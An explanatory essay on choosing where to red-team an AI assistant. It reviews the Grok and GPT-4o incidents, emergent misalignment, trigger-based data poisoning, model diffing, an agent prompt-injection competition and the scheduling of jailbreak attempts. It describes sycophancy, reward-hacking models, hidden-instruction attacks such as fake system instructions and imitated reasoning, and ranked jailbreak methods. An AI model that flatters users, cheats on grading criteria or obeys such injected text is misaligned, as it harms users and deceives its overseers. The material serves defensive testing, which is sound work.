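In May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it would give a specific response on one political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and HBO. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied on the same subject. A team that tested only questions about South Africa might have thought the edit was working as intended. A handful of ordinary questions would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, without any ranking of what to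 test first. The employee had also bypassed xAI's review process, and a churn count includes only recorded edits, so it could have missed a change made this way.

The July failure was harder to find. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the surrounding code had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI traced the behaviour to three of these instructions by removing lines and retesting. The first was to be blunt and not worry about offending people, the second was to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to sound human and keep the reply engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok followed its tone.

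The edit was only three lines, and because those lines were old, a count of newly written prompt text might have been zero, though the change would have shown up as code churn. Anyone following Grok's public prompt would have noticed a different edit from the same few days. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI had just instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. That edit would have led testers to political questions, which are fairly close to the threads where xAI says the fault lay, but not to the threads themselves. A better way to find those threads would have been to read the instruction about tone and ask what Grok would do with a hateful post.

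A few days later, something similar happened that didn't require an edit to the prompt or model, because the web had changed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about MechaHitler.

In a less dramatic example, a two-sentence instruction to limit length made Anthropic's coding assistant write worse code, though it didn't mention code. The limit was 25 words between tool uses and usually 100 in a final reply. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on every change to the assistant's prompt, however small.

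### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed several things, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

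One part of the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ranking the parts by size would have helped little, even with a common unit for comparing a new reward with a new batch of data, because the fault may not have come from any single part. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and afterwards concluded that no launch is small.

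The content of the change was a better clue to the failure than its size. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers they like, so a team that knew about the new reward had a reason to test whether the model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its standard tests generally looked good, and so did a small user trial, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt again before it restored the old model.

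### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) took a safety-trained model and trained it further on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to general remarks such as "I am bored", an effect they called emergent misalignment. A team that chose its tests based on the subject of the training data would have tested the model's code and could have missed these answers.

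In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and tested them on up to 1,414 everyday questions. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model got better at reproducing its training answers. This is some of the best evidence for a link between the amount of change and the amount of failure. But average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

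Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity as it processed each question before the narrow training to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. A team would need access to the model's internals, and scores for some of the questions after training, to do the same. The predictions depended on how the original model represented each question, which can't be learned from counting training examples.

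Training on a few harmless examples can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) trained models on 100 harmless examples from a general set of instructions. Even with the 100 whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety, attacks on the resulting models succeeded more than 52% of the time. A supplier's report that it added "only 100 ordinary conversations" would therefore give the shop little reason to skip its tests.

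#### When clean examples make things worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the number of harmful examples can also be a misleading measure, though it seems better than the total number of examples. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these "poisoned" lists, which contained no German. A copy trained this way can pick up a trait even when the data has no visible connection to that trait. The "clean" lists came from the ordinary model and mentioned other names or none.

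| Training set | Total examples | German replies to messages mentioning Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | 100,000 | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 105,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 clean | 30,000 | 0% |
| 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean | 30,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 poisoned | 30,000 | 0% |

The last three training sets are the same size, and the second and third are nearly the same size, yet their effects are completely different. Messages that didn't mention Michael got no German replies. Longer training doesn't explain the result, since training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took still produced no German.

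Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. When every training example has both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link the trait to the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when a message mentions the name:

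```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they match apart from the name and the trait. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the 30 to 0.015 and raises the result to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples instead leaves it at about 3%.

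The amount of poison still matters. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to learn the trait. The formula is incomplete, because it doesn't predict that another small model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. In some or all of the examples, an assistant cheated on the criteria for a task. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned. This rose to 6.7% when all the examples showed cheating, and to 15.7% when only 20% did. Under a normal assistant prompt, the model trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. The training set with fewer cheating examples therefore produced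 more misalignment, and a team would have seen this only by testing with the passing-grade prompt.

These were small models, and the researchers built the data to produce the effect, so nobody knows how often it happens in commercial training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless data into the training set, can make a model look safe in standard tests. The model may still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from its training, and such cues can be hard to list in advance.

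### Distance moved in the weights

Counting examples doesn't measure what the model learned from them. Another option is to measure how far the weights moved, but this gives only a single figure for the whole model. If two weights move by 3 and 4 and the rest don't change, one measure adds the movements to get 7, and another takes the straight-line distance, which is 5.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several such measures in a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on a digit task only, then measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in this forgetting each measure explained.

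| Measure | What it compares | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weight changes | Weights | 0.34 |
| Weight changes, weighted by importance to the earlier task | Weights | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity | Activity inside the network | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total variation | Output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Forward KL divergence | Output probabilities | 0.96 |

KL divergence is zero if two versions give every output the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. The two measures that did best here both compare outputs, and total variation is the closer of the two to prediction churn. Some large changes to the weights caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. With language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). Both studies measured lost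 ability on other tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety failures.

The direction of a change in the model seems to matter more than its size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of directions in a model's internal activity throughout a narrow round of training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes an "overlap score", which measures how far a training update moves the weights that matter most for safety. The score separated dangerous training sets from safe ones, including some dangerous sets that looked harmless. A supplier could use it to decide which updates to test most heavily, but the shop would still not know which requests to try.

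### What a collection of failures can't show

The changes to Grok, GPT-4o and Anthropic's length limit became public because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often small edits cause failures. Suppose a company edits its prompt 400 times in a year. 380 of the edits change fewer than five lines, and the other 20 are larger. Two of the small edits cause serious failures, a rate of about 0.5%, and none of the large ones do. Even if each large edit had a 5% chance of causing a failure, about ten times the rate for small edits, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 20.

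Meta could calculate rates for its code because its records also included harmless changes. No comparable record for prompts or model updates appears to be public. A company that keeps every version of its prompt could build such a record by logging the size of each edit and the results of the same tests before and after it. Until someone does, the cases support only the conclusion that a small edit can cause a serious failure on a subject the edit never mentions.

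### Prediction churn and regressions

Prediction churn directly measures how the system's responses to requests change, so the team does not have to work out which requests an edit affects. It also reveals changes that do not show up in an average score.

Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant each handle 90 out of 100 test requests correctly. If both fail on the same 10, they may agree on everything. If they share 4 failures, the new version fixes 6 requests and breaks 6 others, so churn is 12%. If they share none, they disagree on 20 requests and churn is 20%. That is the maximum if each request has just one right and one wrong outcome, because at least one version must fail wherever they disagree, and they have only 20 failures between them.

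A request that used to work and now fails is a regression. In the worst of these cases, 10 repairs offset 10 regressions, so the average stays at 90%. The shop may still be worse off if the repairs concern delivery times and the regressions concern refunds.

Large regressions can occur between model versions. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked several language models to write a program while keeping the tests he had put in its documentation. Claude 3 Haiku kept all of the tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A developer could not have predicted from the newer version number that Claude 3.5 Haiku would drop the tests.

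Free text makes churn harder to count because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Jacopin found that Mistral Medium produced 50 different files in 50 runs of the same request, even on the setting meant to reduce randomness, which is 100% churn by a strict definition. Claude Opus 4.6 produced six different versions of a program in ten runs, but every one passed all its tests. The shop should therefore compare decisions, such as whether the assistant paid a refund, rather than the exact wording of replies.

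Decisions vary by chance as well. If a version has a 10% chance of mishandling each request, two runs of that same version will disagree on 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A churn of 18% between the old and new versions might then mean nothing at all. The remedy is to run the old version twice and use the difference as a baseline. Suppose the shop replays old messages of three types:

| Type of request | Old version against itself | Old version against new |
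|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 1% | 2% |
| How do I return something? | 3% | 4% |
| I want a refund, and the rules say no | 4% | 15% |

Refund disputes have changed far more than chance would explain, so testers could start there. This is the closest counterpart to the ranking of Windows binaries, because each type of request has its own figure. No published study appears to have tested whether this approach finds more failures than random testing.

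The method also works for prompts. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok refused to take sides under the May prompt but made a claim under a July prompt that asked for "politically incorrect" answers. The reporters could measure the effect of each prompt without knowing how many lines had changed.

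A high KL divergence doesn't mean the new behaviour is worse. Suppose the old version wrongly paid a certain refund 1% of the time and the new one does so 10% of the time. The KL divergence between the two versions' refund decisions is about 0.07. If the new version also switches its usual greeting, from "Hello" in 90% of replies to "Hi" in 90%, the divergence for the greeting is about 1.76, nearly 25 times as large. A team that ranked changes by divergence alone would investigate the greeting first.

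### Finding out what changed

Churn measures only the amount of change, so someone still has to read the replies to learn how they differ. Model diffing automates part of that reading. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies, so an outside tester could use either.

Both methods compared two models' replies to the same 1,000 messages, taken from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model described the differences between each pair of replies. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a statement such as "model A uses more tables". The second method fed the replies to a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features, which people can often interpret.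 It then looked for features that were active much more often for one model's replies than for the other's.

Kempf and colleagues then checked the statements on 500 new messages. For each pair of replies, a language model judged whether the stated difference was present and, if so, which model showed it. Frequency was the share of pairs in which the difference was present, and accuracy was the share of those pairs in which the statement had named the right model. If the difference was present in 50 of the 500 pairs and the statement named the right model in 45 of them, frequency would be 10% and accuracy 90%. Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each statement was, and a fifth measure was whether the statements held on the messages used to produce them.

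The two methods scored about equally on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the autoencoder method consistently gave less abstract descriptions. For example, it found more vertical bars and hyphens in one model's output, where the other method found more tables.

The researchers tried both methods on three pairs of models. The first pair was a model before and after training on risky financial advice, and both methods detected the harmful advice. The first method's statement about it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new messages (3.4%), so a team that looked only at the most frequent differences could easily have missed it. In the second pair, one model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method detected this, because the assumption never showed in the replies. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both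 methods found undocumented changes in style, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Diffing might have helped OpenAI catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, since it doesn't require a test for sycophancy. If the new model agreed with users more often in ordinary conversations, comparing it with the old one could have shown that. The problem with the May version of Grok would have been even easier to find this way.

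It would have been much less likely to expose the model that answered Michael in German. If one message in 10,000 contains a trigger, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. The shop can improve its chances by using its own customers' messages instead of general conversations, and by adding some that resemble attacks. Even then, it won't know how many differences it has missed, because Kempf and colleagues' measures cover only the differences a method reports. Kempf and colleagues consider the methods too little tested to serve as a safety audit on their own.

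Using more tables is a change but not necessarily a fault, so a tester has to decide which of the reported changes matter. Missing a fault that is the same in both versions is harder to correct. If the old and new assistants both give in when a customer asks for a refund five times, their decisions match, and neither churn nor diffing will reveal the problem. Testers have to find such weaknesses some other way, as they do with old vulnerabilities in code that nobody has touched.

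## Is there a useful equivalent of complexity for prompts, tasks and agents?

A complexity measure doesn't depend on edits, so it might point to a weakness that the old and new versions of an assistant share. Programmers probably make more mistakes in complex code because it has more conditions and paths than they can keep in mind, and a prompt might overload a model in a similar way. The shop's team could count the instructions in the prompt or the tools the model can use, measure how much text the model has to read, or rate how demanding each type of request is. In code, though, complexity scores did little more than pick out long files when researchers used them to look for vulnerabilities.

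### Instructions in the prompt

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included a list of exact words. Each word counted as one instruction, and the lists ran from 10 words to 500. The best model included 68% of the 500. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. In several models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy dropped early and then levelled off at around 7% to 15%. Models also tended to miss words near the end of the list, most noticeably when it had 150 to 200 words.

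Those limits are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test on models from 2026. These models included all 500 words, so Arize had to write longer lists. It puts the new limit at about 2,000 instructions, and GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when the list had 5,000. By that standard, the 60 lines in the shop's system prompt should be easy to follow.

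Other kinds of instruction are much harder to combine. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for a short essay with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software checked every constraint, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement. GPT-5.5 did best but met only 79.8% of the constraints overall. With seven constraints in a prompt, it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models failed to meet all the constraints more than half the time with three constraints or fewer.

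GPT-5.5 followed 99% of 5,000 instructions in one test and about 80% of a dozen or fewer in the other. The number of instructions is a poor measure of complexity unless they are of the same kind. A model meets a requirement to use a word as soon as it writes that word, but it has to keep track of a paragraph count until the end. Vasileva found that each added constraint reduced compliance with structural constraints twice as much as compliance with vocabulary constraints, and hardly affected simple yes-or-no decisions.

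Averaged over all the models, the share of constraints met fell smoothly as prompts got longer:

```
share met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)
```

Here *k* is the number of constraints. The formula gives 41% for eight constraints, but the models met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Failures were nearly independent of one another, so small risks multiply. An assistant that follows each of ten rules 98% of the time will follow all ten about 82% of the time. (Multiplying the average of 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, not 5.7%, because the average mixes strong models with weak ones.)

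A red team usually cares more about one important rule than about a perfect score on all of them, so it needs to know how much the other instructions weaken that rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit in code 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Both models are old, but the shop's team could run the same comparison on its own assistant by sending 200 refund requests under a prompt that contains only the refund rules, then sending them again under the full prompt. If the assistant breaks the rules more often under the full prompt, the prompt's length is a problem regardless of how many instructions it contains.

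### Length and order of the text

Long inputs often come with harder tasks, which makes it difficult to tell whether length itself causes failures. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models by varying the length of the input while keeping the task equally difficult. Their performance was uneven as the input grew. The red team could run a similar test by asking for the same refund at the start of a chat and again after fifty messages about delivery times.

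The closest thing to McCabe's measure of branching comes from an Emory University thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*. It tested six open-source models on trivia questions, with instructions either to answer them in order or to jump from one question to another. Jumping reduced accuracy by up to 72%. Between 33% and 60% of the failures came from following the instructions in the wrong order, not from lack of knowledge.

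Both conditions used the same kind of question, so the order of the instructions is a likely cause of the extra failures. A system prompt can have jumps too, such as "if the order is more than 30 days old, use the rules in section 4, unless the item is faulty". A team could count these jumps and start by testing the requests that depend on several of them. But leading models may handle jumps much better than the six in the thesis, given how quickly models improved at including lists of words.

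### Tools and permissions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and a goal for the attacker. Some attackers typed their instructions into the chat, and others hid them in data the agent would read, like the planted product review at the shop. The table shows the share of user sessions in which each approach succeeded.

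| What the agent did wrong | Attack typed into the chat | Attack hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden attacks were nearly five times as successful overall and nearly nine times as successful at getting the agent to take a forbidden action. Contestants chose their own methods, and some scenarios may have been easier than others, so where the attack was hidden may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large and appears in every category that had both kinds of attack.

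These rates don't show whether agents with more tools are easier to attack. A plain count of tools seems a poor measure anyway, because it gives a tool that looks up opening hours the same weight as one that pays refunds. The competition's results suggest instead counting pairs of a source that outsiders can write to and an action that could do harm. Customers can write to the shop's assistant through the chat and through reviews, and the assistant can pay refunds and display order details, which makes four pairs. Connecting it to the shop's email inbox would raise the count to six, but adding a tool for opening hours wouldn't change it. This measure is an inference from the competition, so a team would have to check whether it predicts successful attacks.

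### The demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed counterpart to a complexity metric. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on every scale, following written descriptions of each level. For example, in one puzzle Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

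Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and used them to give each of 15 models ability scores on the same scales. In their simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. For actual predictions, they trained a separate program to estimate the chance of success from all the ratings. It did better than predictors that used the question's text instead of the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. This matters to a red team because it will mostly be writing new requests.

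Unlike most code metrics, the scales also separate difficulty from size. Ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they take no more mathematical skill. Zhou and colleagues measure size on its own scale, called volume, so that a long, easy request doesn't look difficult. Another scale rates how unusual a question is, since a model may answer a familiar one from memory.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reduces demand to a single number, the time a task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Many reasonable changes to the statistics lower the recent estimates and often raise the corresponding figures for an 80% success rate. Time is probably too coarse a measure for the shop, because an honest refund request and a fraudulent one take a person about equally long to process.

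### Questions that people find easy

If a team has no rated scales and first tests the requests that look difficult to people, it would miss failures on requests that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are all easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every variant in a group right across repeated tries.

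Since people find all the questions easy, human judgement would put the whole exam at the bottom of the list. But the exam can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. It also includes no hard questions, which might have produced even more failures.

The skill a question requires is a better clue to errors than its difficulty. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of the errors to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. The 73% figure is less useful for choosing targets than it sounds, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) use images.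 If all the visual errors came from those questions, testing them first would give a lift of about 1.3, or slightly more if they also produced other errors.

Two other visual tests compare people with models directly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting connected shapes, and *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about where objects are in a scene after something has moved.

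| Questions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* | 96.1% | GPT-5.5: 10.6%; Claude Fable 5: 3.5% |
| Which objects are closer, or to the left, in *FlowBench* | 87.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 94.2%; Claude Fable 5.1: 89.5% |
| Which objects are near enough to count, in *FlowBench* | 71.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 85.6%; Claude Fable 5.1: 80.6% |

The puzzles were easy for people and nearly impossible for the models. In *FlowBench*, however, people and models both did worse on questions about distance, so the kind of question that was harder for people was also harder for the models, even though the models did better on both kinds. Perhaps human judgement can rank requests by difficulty when they need the same skill but not when they need different ones. That is a guess from very little data, since only three people took the puzzle test, and people and models answered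 different sets of questions in *FlowBench*.

The models in *An Exam for Active Observers* also solved mostly different puzzles from one another, so a list of requests that are difficult for one model may not suit its replacement.

### Measures from inside the network

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because a few inputs can run most of the code while using little of what the network has learned. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces a number for each input, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a chosen threshold. Uncovered neurons might correspond to untested behaviour.

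The result depends heavily on the threshold. If a set of tests pushes nine neurons out of ten above 0.1 but only four above 0.75, coverage is 90% at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and it found unusual behaviour even after coverage had reached 100%. Because high coverage can be so easy to reach, a team can't learn much from it about what its tests have missed.

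Researchers have tried finer versions of neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that splits each neuron's normal range into sections and checks how many of them the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more basic doubt, that coverage may have little to do with failure. Even a good coverage score would only help the shop judge its existing tests, not choose which request to try next. The shop also can't measure coverage itself, because it can't see inside its supplier's model.

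#### Choosing inputs by uncertainty

Another approach uses only the output of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. *DeepGini* (2019) ranks tests by how uncertain the classifier is about each one. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose a classifier sorts the shop's messages into deliveries, returns and refunds. A message with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores about 0.04. A message with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores about 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three categories, so a tester should check it first.

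Simple methods of ranking tests have better support than neuron coverage. A replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), favoured them. Ranking reduces the number of answers that a person has to check, which is often the expensive part. It doesn't reduce the number of tests to run, because the network has to process every input before anyone can rank them.

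The evidence is about classifiers, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable demonstration for language models. The formula is hard to apply to free text because a model's wording of a refusal can vary even when its decision to refuse doesn't. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) examines part of the question in language models, using tests that include reworded versions of the same problem. A team could avoid the wording problem by sending the same request 20 times and applying the formula to the decisions. Ten refunds and ten refusals would score 0.5, the maximum for two outcomes.

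An assistant that pays a fraudulent refund 20 times out of 20 would score zero because it is never uncertain. This ranking would therefore put one of the shop's worst failures last.

### Failing at a task and complying with a harmful request

Demand scores have the same weakness. They estimate whether a model can do what someone asks, but a model that complies with a harmful request is able to do the task and should have refused. In one of the competition's scenarios, attackers got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. The purchase made few demands on the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was among the most robust in the competition. Some attackers disguised their text as new system instructions. Others imitated the model's own reasoning to make it seem that the model had already approved the purchase.

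The form of an attack can matter more than its task. One template from the competition, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compared each model's vulnerability to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, a correlation the paper calls "non-negligible", but there were too many exceptions to rely on it. If models complied because they weren't capable enough to notice an attack, the more capable ones should have been much safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly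 at all. Newer models may show a clearer pattern, but these results give a team little reason to assume that a stronger model needs less testing.

The competition also points to a limit on ranking by likelihood. Gray Swan AI collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single attempt, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and after ten attempts most models had failed on nearly all of them. At those base rates, even a perfect ranking would have a lift of only 1.7 to 5 after one attempt, and about 1 after ten. When almost everything fails, ranking by how much harm a failure would do, or by how few attempts are needed to cause one, makes more sense.

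Some harmful failures do come from lack of ability. If the assistant loses track of the refund limit in a long prompt, an honest customer may get too much money back, and a measure of demand could help find that. A customer who pretends to be the manager exploits the assistant's tendencies instead. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the scales of Zhou and colleagues to measure these tendencies, which it calls propensities, separately from ability. The shop's team could try a rough version by rating each type of request for the pressure it puts on the assistant as well as for its difficulty. "I'm the manager, refund this now" would score close to zero for difficulty but high for pressure, so the team would test it on the first day.

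## Do past failures show where the next ones will be found?

After the first day of testing, the shop's team has a list of attacks that worked. In code, components with one past vulnerability were far more likely than others to need another security fix, so the list may be more useful than any score the team could calculate in advance. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) tests one version of this idea on AI models. It examines which attacks a team should try first if it can make only a few attempts on each harmful request.

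### Starting with the attacks that worked before

The researchers measured how often each of 30 published jailbreak methods worked on a set of 50 harmful requests. They then tried the methods on a different set of requests in order of past success, stopping at the first jailbreak or after five attempts. For comparison, they also tried the methods in a random order.

| Model | First attempt, by past success | First attempt, random | Within five, by past success | Within five, random |
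|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 15% | 99% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59% | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 5% | 77% | 19% |

On GPT-5.2, the record gave a lift of about 7 on the first attempt and 4 within five attempts. On the other two models, the lift within five attempts was only 1.2, because at least one method worked on most requests by then. The record was most useful when attempts were scarce or the model was hard to break.

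The exact lifts are less certain than they look, because the random order seems to have been a single shuffled list. If the researchers had reshuffled the methods for every request, a 15% success rate on the first attempt would imply at most about 40% within three attempts, but the reported figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 72%. A weak method probably came first on the list and a strong one soon after, so another shuffle could have given quite different results.

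The record did carry over to requests that weren't used to build it, which is what a red team needs. But it ranks methods of attack rather than parts of a system. The shop's team might learn that impersonating staff works better than pleading, but would still have to decide whether to try it on refunds, order details or gift cards. A record of failures by type of request could help with that decision, though the study doesn't test one.

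### Updating the record during a test

A record can go out of date, so the researchers also tried orders that change as results come in. One of these uses a method called Thompson sampling. It turns each attack's past success rate into a small number of imaginary successes and failures, then adds the real results to them:

```
successes = 5 × past rate + 1
failures  = 5 × (1 − past rate) + 1
estimated rate = successes / (successes + failures)
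```

Suppose attack A worked 60% of the time in the past and attack B worked 30% of the time. A starts with 4 successes and 3 failures, so its estimated rate is 4/7, or 0.571. B starts with 2.5 successes and 4.5 failures, which gives 0.357. If A then fails five times in a row, its estimate falls to 4/12, or 0.333, and B moves ahead.

The 5 in the formula sets how much weight the team gives its old results. The researchers measured each past rate on 50 requests but counted it as only five attempts, so a few new failures could overturn it. If they had used 50 instead of 5, A would have needed 49 failures in a row to fall behind B.

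Before each request, the method draws a random number for each attack from the range of success rates that the attack's results make plausible. It puts the attack with the highest number first, rather than the one with the highest estimate. At the start, B would rank above A about 20% of the time. After A's five failures, B would rank above A about 53% of the time. Because of the randomness, attacks with poor results or few trials still occasionally go first.

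Those chances lower the first-attempt success rate when the old record is accurate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the fixed order. On Gemma-4-26B, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 59%. It did better than the fixed order on GPT-5.2, with 43% compared with 36%. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off on older models. Relying on what had already worked usually did better on the first attempt, while exploring more usually did as well or better within ten attempts.

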